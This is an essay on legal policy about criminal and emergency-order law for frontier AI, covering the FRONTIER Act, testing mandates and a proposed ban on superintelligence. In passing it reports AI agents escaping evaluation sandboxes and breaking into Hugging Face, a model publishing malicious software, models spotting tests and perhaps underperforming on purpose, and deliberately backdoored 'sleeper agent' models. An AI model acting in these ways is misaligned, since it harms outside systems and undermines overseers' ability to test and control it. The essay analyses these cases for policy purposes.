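In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require frontier developers to take part in an Energy Department testing program before deploying a model, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The bill has no criminal penalty and would not require developers to achieve any particular result.

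The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) followed on July 23, 2026, three days after OpenAI said its agents were connected to the break-in at Hugging Face. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin, one of the bill's six sponsors, cited the escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors." The bill lets the government stop a model, but like California's law, it leaves large developers to choose most of their own tests.

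| Bill | Required testing | Penalty for skipping it | Official power to stop a model | Penalty for defying that power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Government-designed evaluation before deployment | Civil fine of up to $1 million a day | Prohibition after a review | Up to 10 years in prison if knowing; civil fines |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Participation in an Energy Department program | Civil fine of at least $1 million a day | None | None |
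| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Whatever the developer's own framework requires, subject to federal minimum standards | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day | Emergency order to suspend or restrict a model | Civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison, a $1 million fine or both if willful |

### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the state laws and uses the same thresholds: a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It adds cyber weapons to the weapons that a model might help someone develop.

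Under the FRONTIER Act's single-incident rule, ten unconnected attacks that each killed ten people would not count as a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's liability bill instead adds up the harm over twelve months.

The bill specifies how large the disaster must be but not how likely. If experts disagreed about the chance of disaster by a factor of a thousand, as in the earlier example, the Secretary would have to decide whether the risk was "material". The word "imminent" is less restrictive than it seems, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A model that could help someone build a biological weapon next year arguably presents that risk today.

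The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too imminent. A final order requires a written finding that explains the facts and the main reasons. If the Commerce Department has published methods for judging such risks, it must also include a technical assessment that applies them.

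Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1. The developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until April 10 to hold the hearing and rule, and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The provisional order expires by April 15. Before then, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days, until mid-July. Each renewal lasts up to another 90 days and requires a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary must lift the order earlier if the danger has passed or the developer has met the order's conditions.

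Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional claims. The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must handle the case as fast as possible. The court can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court decides otherwise.

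The order also covers modified versions of the model, so a developer cannot evade the order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. Later models trained substantially on the model's outputs are covered too, unless the order exempts them. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and helps them violate it.

Defying a stop order can cost a company $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that earns $10 billion a year from one model takes in about $27 million a day, so if prosecutors could prove only one violation a day, it might pay the penalty and keep operating. The attorney general can also ask for an injunction, which the court must grant on proof that someone has violated the order or is about to. A manager who ignores an injunction can be jailed for contempt of court, even if lawmakers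 create no new crime.

The new crime would apply even before a judge had issued an injunction. It would cover anyone who willfully violates an emergency order, or who willfully directs, induces or procures a violation. American courts usually take "willfully" to mean that people knew their conduct was unlawful. Prosecutors could easily prove this if the person had read an order naming the model and describing the restrictions. An executive who told her staff to ignore the order would be guilty even if she did not operate the model herself.

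### Support, criticism and status

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft that also covered the workforce and cybersecurity. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes opposition to that draft from industry, civil society and labor groups. The narrower bill was better received. According to Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organization, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date but wanted further changes.

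Suhas Subramanyam, another sponsor, said the bill was "not perfect". In August he was pushing for a September committee vote and new language on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

The bill's warning system is narrower than its emergency power. Independent verification organizations must tell the Secretary within 72 hours if they find an imminent catastrophic risk, but only "very large" developers have to hire one. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents, but the official who receives the reports has no duty to pass them to the Secretary, and the Secretary has no duty to act.

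The bill would also override parts of state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. States could no longer require an outside evaluation as a condition of releasing a model, so they could not make it a crime to release a model without one.

In early September the FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Even the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had not reached a vote of the full House by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

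### What makes a model untested?

A stop order says which model it covers. An offense of deploying an untested model has to define both the model and the test.

Developers often change a model after evaluating it. Treating every small update as a new untested model would make them commit the offense constantly, but exempting all updates would let a developer test an early version and then train it to be far more capable. The FRONTIER Act requires a new transparency report after a "substantial modification", such as releasing the model's weights or adding a feature that "necessitates" a fresh risk assessment. That wording is too circular for a criminal law, because a developer would have to know whether a new assessment was necessary before it knew whether the law required one. A clearer rule would rely on measurable changes, such as any update that used more than a stated amount of computing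 power or gave the model access to new tools.

An offense that covers internal deployment must exempt evaluation, because nobody can evaluate a model without running it. It could apply once the company uses the model for real work, such as writing its software or managing its servers. But the July break-in happened during an evaluation, so this offense would not have covered it. Preventing a similar incident would require a separate duty to contain dangerous tests, which is closer to what Subramanyam wanted to add.

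Even a developer that ran a test on the right model may have learned little from it. In Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity evaluations, a model gained unauthorized access in about 1 run in 23,500. If a model misbehaved at that rate and the runs were independent, a developer that ran 1,000 tests would have this chance of seeing at least one case:

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^1,000 ≈ 4%

A developer would need about 70,000 test runs for a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous behavior that occurs in about 1 run out of 23,000. About 300 would be enough for a behavior that occurs in 1 run out of 100. The developer doesn't know in advance how rare the behavior is, and so can't be sure how many runs are enough. The effort put into each run also matters, because a model may fail a task with simple instructions but succeed with better tools or more time.

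More runs don't help if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release Claude model nearly always considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. Such awareness could distort tests of ability as well as behavior if a model deliberately performed below its best, though it doesn't prove that the Claude model would behave worse outside tests.

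No frontier model is fully tested in this sense. If inadequate testing were a crime, a jury would have to decide how many runs, how much effort and how much realism were enough, and qualified experts would testify for both sides. The developer could not have known the answer when it released the model, so it would not have had fair warning. Making it a crime to skip a specified test would mostly avoid that dispute.

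The simpler crime is also easier to evade, because a developer could run a token version of each test for an hour and claim to have complied. The law therefore has to describe the tests in some detail without requiring a jury to judge their quality.

### The elixir that nobody tested

American drug law developed in response to the same problem. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had checked the product's flavor, appearance and smell but not its safety, and the product killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

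No federal law required a safety test. Officials could bring a case only because Massengill had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it didn't. The company paid a $26,100 fine for misbranding. If it had called the product a "solution", it would probably not have broken federal law.

In 1938 Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The Food and Drug Administration judges the clinical trials, so prosecutors who charge a company with shipping an unapproved drug do not have to persuade a jury that its trials were too small. A company that disagrees with the agency can appeal, but it can't sell the drug first and defend its trials in court later.

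A frontier AI law could separate the two decisions in a similar way without adopting full licensing. A technical agency would publish a list of required tests, stating the minimum number of runs, the tools the model must have and which changes require a retest. It would be a crime to knowingly release a frontier model, or use it for real work inside the company, without completing the listed tests. The agency would decide whether those tests were good enough, and could revise the list for future models and order more testing through civil enforcement.

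The agency could also approve substitute tests in advance, so that a developer could use its own stricter test without relying on a prosecutor's leniency. Another exception should cover urgent repairs. If a developer discovered that its current model was helping people attack hospitals, it should be able to notify the agency, deploy a corrected version at once and test it afterward.

The law should not treat a model as untested because it detected the test. A developer chooses whether to run an evaluation but can't fully control whether the model detects it. The agency could instead require developers to measure and report how often the model appears to detect the test. A developer that did so would have complied even if the rate was high.

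The drug comparison is weakest on test quality. A pill has the same chemical composition in a trial as in a pharmacy, and regulators have had decades to learn what a convincing trial looks like. An AI agency's first list of required tests would include some useless ones, and a manager could still face prison for skipping one. This is a reason to begin with a short list of tests for the most serious dangers and to remove tests that every new model passes or fails.

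### Applying the four tests

| Test | Deploying a model without a required evaluation | Continuing after a stop order |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Met if the listed tests can reveal serious dangers, though many untested models will be harmless | Met more easily, because an official has identified a danger in a particular model; the official may still be wrong |
| Wrongfulness | Met if the developer knew that nobody had run the test; doubtful if it ran a stricter one | Met if the violation is willful, unless the order was unlawful or obeying it would have caused greater harm |
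| Last resort | Doubtful while fines remain low and audits are new; stronger for managers whose personal gain exceeds any fine they could pay | Largely met, because the order itself is a milder measure; contempt of court already covers defiance of an injunction |
| Enforceability | Good for public releases if the list is specific; poor for internal use and for any charge of inadequate testing | Good, because the order gives notice of what must stop; harder if the company defies it in secret |

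The two acts differ most on the last-resort test. Under Romney's bill, a developer that released a model two weeks before finishing its evaluation would have paid at most $14 million. If the early release was worth $2 billion, as in the earlier example, that fine was far too low, and Congress should consider raising it before adding prison. A developer that defies a stop order has already rejected a milder measure, and if the danger is real, more people may be exposed to it every day while the government tries to collect a fine.

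A developer that skips a test because it is sure of its model substitutes its own judgment for the evidence the law requires. If it defies a stop order, it also rejects an official decision that it could have contested. Someone may still have a good reason to disobey an order briefly, for example if hospitals rely on the model and need a few hours to switch to another system. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary limit an order to particular uses and set a timetable, which should make such conflicts rare. A defense for people who chose the lesser evil could cover the remaining cases.

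### Would a stop order come too late?

A stop order can come too late to prevent harm because AI agents can act very quickly. When Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during an evaluation, 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The Secretary could hardly have learned of the problem in that time, let alone written an order.

There was more warning before the Hugging Face incident. A team at OpenAI noticed the problem around May 26, when agents were already reaching the internet. If this counted as a loss of control, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report by about May 29, six weeks before an agent found the Hugging Face credentials on July 10. But nothing known in May pointed clearly to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the Secretary might have had no power to act. The attack was over within days, and OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were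 responsible.

The objection is therefore right about sudden incidents, but it is weaker against dangers that last. A model that gives expert help with weapons may be public for months, and a company may use a model that resists control in its own research for even longer. An order in the second week could prevent most of that exposure. But once a developer has published a model's weights, an order cannot retrieve the copies, so for open models the decision has to come before release.

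For faster harms, the law could require developers to stop without waiting for an official's order. A developer that knew its agents had left their sandbox and were attacking another company's systems would have to halt them at once, and a manager who knowingly let them continue would commit a crime. The threshold for this duty could be much lower than for an emergency order, because pausing one test for a day is much less disruptive than suspending a major product. An on-call responder who wrongly thought the alarm was harmless would not be guilty, because the crime requires knowledge of the attack.

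The government could also let inspectors inside frontier developers halt a particular test for a few days, while only a senior official could suspend a product used by millions. US mine inspectors have a similar power. If they find an imminent danger, they must order miners out of the affected area immediately, and an operator who knowingly disobeys can go to prison for up to a year.

### Too much power for one official?

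The Secretary of Commerce is a political appointee whom the president can dismiss at any time. Section 8 requires the Secretary to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but not to get that official's agreement. It also lets the Secretary choose the officer who hears the developer's challenge. A provisional order could keep a company's main product offline for 45 days before any ordinary court review. That could decide a close race between companies. After the government's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, other developers might reasonably worry about politically motivated orders.

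The U.S. House of Representatives text includes some protections against this. The Secretary must send every order to congressional committees within three days and publish final orders, and cannot issue a second provisional order for the same conduct unless the facts are materially different. Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still act against a developer on other grounds, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

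Drug law suggests officials may use such a power too rarely as well as too often. Since 1962 the US health secretary has been able to immediately suspend approval of a drug that presents an imminent hazard, and cannot delegate that decision. Joseph Califano used the power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal buildup of acid in the blood. A court refused to block him. No secretary is known to have used the power since, partly because companies usually withdraw a dangerous drug when the agency asks them to.

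The prison term makes the limits on court review more troubling. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld convictions for breaking wartime price controls even though the defendants could not contest the controls at trial, because they could have challenged them earlier in a special court. The FRONTIER Act similarly lets developers challenge final orders in Washington but bars anyone from contesting an order's validity in a later enforcement case.

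Criminal penalties for defying provisional orders are harder to defend. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), a couple had made a drug that was illegal only under a temporary federal order. The statute barred courts from reviewing such orders, but the Supreme Court read it as still allowing defendants to challenge the order at their criminal trial, and upheld the convictions. The FRONTIER Act seems to leave less room for this reading, since it lets courts review a provisional order only after a final one, in a separate lawsuit. If the provisional order expired and no final order followed, an executive could face prison for disobeying an order that no court had power to review on ordinary grounds.

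Congress could correct this by letting developers ask a judge to review a provisional order within a week, and by stating that defendants may challenge its validity at trial if no judge has upheld it. The order would stay in force during the review, so a developer could not use the review to keep a dangerous model running. The judge would have to assess difficult technical evidence quickly and would probably defer to the Secretary in most cases. Even so, the Secretary would have to produce that evidence within days instead of weeks, which would make it harder to issue an order for political reasons.

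## Should building superintelligence be a crime?

A stop order applies to an existing model. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, want the law to apply earlier to superintelligence, AI that would surpass people at nearly every kind of mental work. On September 3, 2026, they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would make building such a system a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. They introduced it on September 23, and its text is public as Senate bill S. 5493.

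### What the bill would forbid

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of Sanders and Casar's plan, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system would qualify if it could "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It would also qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

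The first definition seems to have narrowed by the time Casar and Sanders introduced the bill. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks to qualify. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also describes AI that exceeds human cognition, not AI that matches it.

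The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Development of any system trained with 10^25 or more operations would also pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired its staff and written safety rules. Developers would then need a charter from the department and its approval before each public release.

A third prohibition, which may matter most in practice, would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic." The libertarian magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of such a characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, get around restrictions to hack into computers, help people design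 weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. Recklessness would be enough for criminal penalties.

Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, explains that this means dissolving a company by force, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. No company could absorb that as a business expense, but innocent employees and customers would lose more than they would from a fine. A dissolved company's assets normally go to pay its creditors, and a frontier developer's most valuable assets include its models' weights. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but it would need similar control over lesser banned models, or a bankruptcy sale could put them back into use.

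Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse on January 3, 2027 if Congress does not pass it. In November, Casar said that in the next Congress he wanted a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI.

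### How close is the comparison with nuclear weapons?

The sponsors describe a 20-year maximum as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but the Atomic Energy Act is much harsher. Someone who knowingly helps develop an atomic weapon without authority faces at least 25 years in prison, five more than the proposed maximum for superintelligence. A different federal statute, on helping a terrorist group or hostile state with a weapons program, does set a 20-year maximum.

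| Offense | Required state of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| Possessing weapons-grade material or operating a reactor without a license | Willfulness | Up to 10 years; up to life if meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation |
| Helping the nuclear weapons program of a "foreign terrorist power" | Willfulness or knowledge | Up to 20 years |
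| Violating the superintelligence bill | Recklessness can be enough | Up to 20 years |

The two laws also identify what they forbid differently. The Atomic Energy Act controls "special nuclear material", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, and defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is to be a weapon, a prototype or a test device. A laboratory can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample before anybody has built a bomb with it. A power plant operator does not commit the weapons offense, however much energy the plant produces, because the plant has another purpose.

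Building superintelligence does not require a distinctive material like plutonium. Developers train dangerous and harmless models on the same kinds of chips, and they can measure a model's abilities only as training proceeds. The bill's definition also does not depend on purpose, so it would cover a system built solely to cure cancer if that system outperformed people at most other tasks. The sponsors left purpose out deliberately because they fear that people could lose control of a system whatever its makers intended. As a result, jurors could not rely on a defendant's purpose to separate guilty developers from innocent ones.

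### Would developers have fair warning?

Under the legality principle, a court may convict someone only under a law that existed when they acted and that stated clearly enough what it prohibited. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so Congress could not punish a developer for training a model before the ban took effect. It could punish the developer for keeping the model afterward, because possession continues. Since the bill bans possession, developers who already had a prohibited model could face prosecution as soon as the ban took effect.

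American courts usually accept questions of degree in criminal laws, as the Supreme Court did for antitrust law in *Nash*. But in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down part of a sentencing law as too vague. That part covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", and judges had been applying it by imagining the typical version of each crime and guessing how risky it was. The Court distinguished this from laws under which a jury assesses the risk of the defendant's actual conduct.

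A charge that a trait "could lead to" superintelligence would be closer to the rejected kind. Jurors would have to imagine a series of future inventions. To find recklessness, they would also have to decide whether the developer knowingly ignored a substantial risk that its model had such a trait. Charges based on the listed traits would be safer, especially if the law specified how to test for them.

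The phrase "match or exceed human cognitive performance" does not specify which humans a model should be compared with. Suppose a model beats the average adult on 95 of 100 tasks, the average professional on 60 and the world's best specialist on 15. The model would be illegal if the standard were the average adult or the average professional, because it is better at most tasks, but legal if the standard were the best specialists. The phrase also does not specify which tasks to test, or how much time and computing power the model may use on each.

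If the benchmark is an average adult, frontier models of late 2026 arguably already meet the September 3 definition. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and models have improved greatly since. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually refers to AI that equals human reasoning, so a definition with the words "match or exceed" might cover Astra where one with only "exceed" would not. Brockman had a product to promote, but a prosecutor could still present his statement to a jury.

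Current models are even more likely to have precursor traits. Reason points out that the bill's sponsors said today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's contribution to research. The bill would therefore probably outlaw the leading developers' main products on the day it took effect. Legislators may want that, but they should say so openly instead of relying on a list of warning signs.

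Supporters reply that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, an argument that Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* attributes to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Drug law supports this argument. Since 1986 federal law has banned substances "substantially similar" to certain illegal drugs, and chemists testify about the similarity. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), though, the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness objection partly because prosecutors had to prove what the seller knew. A superintelligence offense that requires only recklessness would give defendants less protection.

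A drug seller can also have a substance analyzed before selling it, whereas a developer has to train a model to test it. Developers can only partly forecast the results. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the company used much smaller models to forecast accurately how well GPT-4 would predict text, the main task language models are trained on. Particular abilities were harder to forecast, and on one test where larger models had done worse, GPT-4 reversed the trend.

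Developers can test a model at intervals during training. If the law made it a crime to keep training after a specified test revealed a forbidden ability, developers would know when to stop. They would have much less warning if the crime were simply producing a superintelligence.

### Computing power, tests or a license

Computing power is the easiest basis for a definition because a developer can calculate it in advance. For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, multiplied by the number of tokens, the words or word fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would need about

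6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 10^25 operations

which is the threshold for the proposed pause. But computing power is a poor measure of danger. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods were halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in a little over two years. A fixed threshold would gradually let more capable models through, while lowering it would cover more developers who pose no danger.

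Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act combines the two approaches. According to the bill tracker CongressDocket, it applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and separately defines superintelligence by features such as long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. The bill's definition of deployment, reproduced by Congress.wiki, covers only access outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore use a superintelligence for its own research without deploying it under the bill, although that might be the most dangerous use.

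Definitions based on tested abilities track the danger more closely, but tests become outdated, and a model capable of planning a takeover might deliberately fail them. Developers would also have an incentive to stop looking for abilities that could make their work illegal.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed a licensing system in a 2024 model bill. A new agency would sort AI systems into four levels of concern, with the second beginning at 10^24 operations. Developers of more worrying systems would need separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment, and officials would score each application against criteria. The fourth level was for systems too dangerous to permit for the foreseeable future, but the draft left its definition to the agency. The draft also included criminal penalties and emergency powers.

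A licensing offense largely avoids the vagueness problem, because a developer knows whether it has a permit. Experts may still disagree about whether a planned model would be superintelligent, but they would do so during the application review, before anyone risked prison. However, licensing gives the agency great power over an industry, and under the Center's draft the agency could tighten its rules more easily than relax them. Congress itself should set the computing threshold and the criminal sentence, and let the agency decide which applicants are safe enough.

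### Stopping it before it exists

Supporters of a ban argue that a superintelligence might be impossible to switch off, which would make the harm irreversible, so the law would have to work before the system existed. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill for reasons like these. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity."

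In the Office of Senator Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors also cite promises that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each made to stop or pause development if their safeguards could not keep up. After the break-ins of July 2026, the sponsors concluded that voluntary promises were not enough.

The argument from irreversibility is a good reason to act early, but it makes the offense harder to define. A ban on finished superintelligence is fairly narrow but might come too late, while a ban on precursors would take effect in time but cover systems that millions of people already use and that may never lead to a catastrophe. Casar's idea of a narrower bill could reduce this conflict if the bill prohibited a development practice rather than a capability. For example, it could be a crime to let an AI system design and train its successor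 without a qualified person approving each major training run. Developers would know whether they had that approval, even if nobody could agree on how intelligent the system was.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, supports an AI agency and sees arguments for a temporary pause. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country on all research into superhuman AI. He thinks such a ban is too broad, would guarantee that the United States fell behind, and does not adequately account for how hard it is to measure AI abilities. He also objects that it focuses on hypothetical dangers at the expense of present ones.

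Marcus instead recommends a proposal by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Under it, work on narrow tools and on systems well below the frontier could continue. Developers could build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only if they "can demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they have enough alignment, control and oversight. Marcus likes that this gives companies a standard to meet, whereas only Congress could lift a permanent ban.

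The two approaches might have the same effect for the next few years, because perhaps no developer could give such assurance. If safety research succeeded, a developer with convincing evidence could go ahead under Aguirre's rule but would still be committing a crime under the Sanders-Casar bill. People who think nobody could ever verify control over something much smarter than themselves will prefer the permanent ban, since the authority might be fooled and would not get a second chance. For everyone else, Aguirre's rule provides nearly the same protection while prohibiting less. It would still need to make building without permission a crime.

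### A ban in one country

An American ban would stop some of the world's leading developers but not their foreign rivals. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If he is right, a country that stops alone gives up the benefits of superintelligence while remaining exposed to its dangers. Limited access to advanced chips would constrain foreign rivals, as it would developers that move abroad, but that constraint may not last.

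The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, and Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The ban on biological weapons is a closer precedent for criminal law. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires each member to prohibit these weapons on its own territory, and in 1990 the United States made developing them a crime punishable by up to life in prison. A treaty on superintelligence could similarly require every member to punish unlicensed training.

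Matching laws in different countries are not enough without inspections. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program. Reagan and Gorbachev's treaty on intermediate-range missiles provided for inspections. The largest training runs need big data centers and a lot of electricity, which inspectors could find more easily than a small weapons laboratory, at least until better methods reduce the computing power required.

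While other countries remain free to continue developing superintelligence, a temporary domestic pause is easier to defend than a permanent ban. A pause could give diplomats time to negotiate, and Congress could let it expire if the negotiations failed.

### Is training a model a form of speech?

A ban on superintelligence research raises free-speech objections because the First Amendment protects scientific publications and, to some extent, computer code. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but accepted that the government may have more power to regulate what the code does.

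Training a frontier model involves running thousands of chips for weeks, which looks more like operating a factory than publishing an article. A licensing rule for large training runs would therefore have a reasonable chance of being upheld in court. The government would find it harder to punish a researcher who published a better training method, even if others could use it to build a superintelligence. Publishing a model's weights falls between these cases, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether weights count as speech.

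Nuclear law shows how a ban on building something can turn into a ban on discussing it. In 1979 the U.S. government used the Atomic Energy Act to get a court order temporarily blocking the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. An AI statute should state that it covers training and running systems, not publishing or teaching ideas about them.

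The precursor ban would also threaten safety research. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave deceptively. The models wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. Read literally, a ban on developing any system that can deceive humans would make this experiment a crime. An exemption for licensed safety research would solve much of the problem if small laboratories could get a license quickly.

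### Applying the four tests

A ban meets the harm test only if the danger is likely enough to justify what people would give up. If each life is valued at $10 million, the death of all 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A permanent ban that cost $100 trillion in lost benefits, roughly a year of world economic output, and removed the whole risk would be worthwhile if the chance of extinction exceeded 1 in 800. If the ban removed only a tenth of the risk because of rivals abroad, the chance would have to exceed 1 in 80. A pause that cost $1 trillion and removed the same tenth would be worthwhile above 1 in 8,000.

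These illustrative figures support temporary and international measures, but not conclusively. An optimist could estimate the lost benefits to be far higher, and the probability of extinction is even more disputed than the probabilities of other risks in this field.

A developer that believes its system may well kill everyone and builds it anyway easily meets the wrongfulness test, because nobody else has agreed to take that risk. The test is much harder to meet for someone who merely possesses a model with a listed trait. Evading a licensing process is also wrong if the process is fair and gives developers a real chance to make their case.

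Fines are a weak substitute for criminal penalties because a company that expects superintelligence to make it the most powerful business in history could rationally risk any fine it could pay. The last-resort test still requires the state to offer a license and issue a stop order before it prosecutes, unless the developer has hidden its work.

Whether a ban on building superintelligence can be enforced depends almost entirely on how the crime is defined. Jurors cannot reliably decide whether a system surpasses humanity, but investigators can trace chips, electricity and permits. Congress could therefore make it a crime to knowingly carry out a training run above a set size without a license, or to continue one after the licensing authority has ordered a halt. It could also instruct the authority to refuse licenses for superintelligence until someone shows that it is safe. A sentence of up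 to 20 years would be easier to defend for these offenses than for recklessly possessing a model with a precursor trait.
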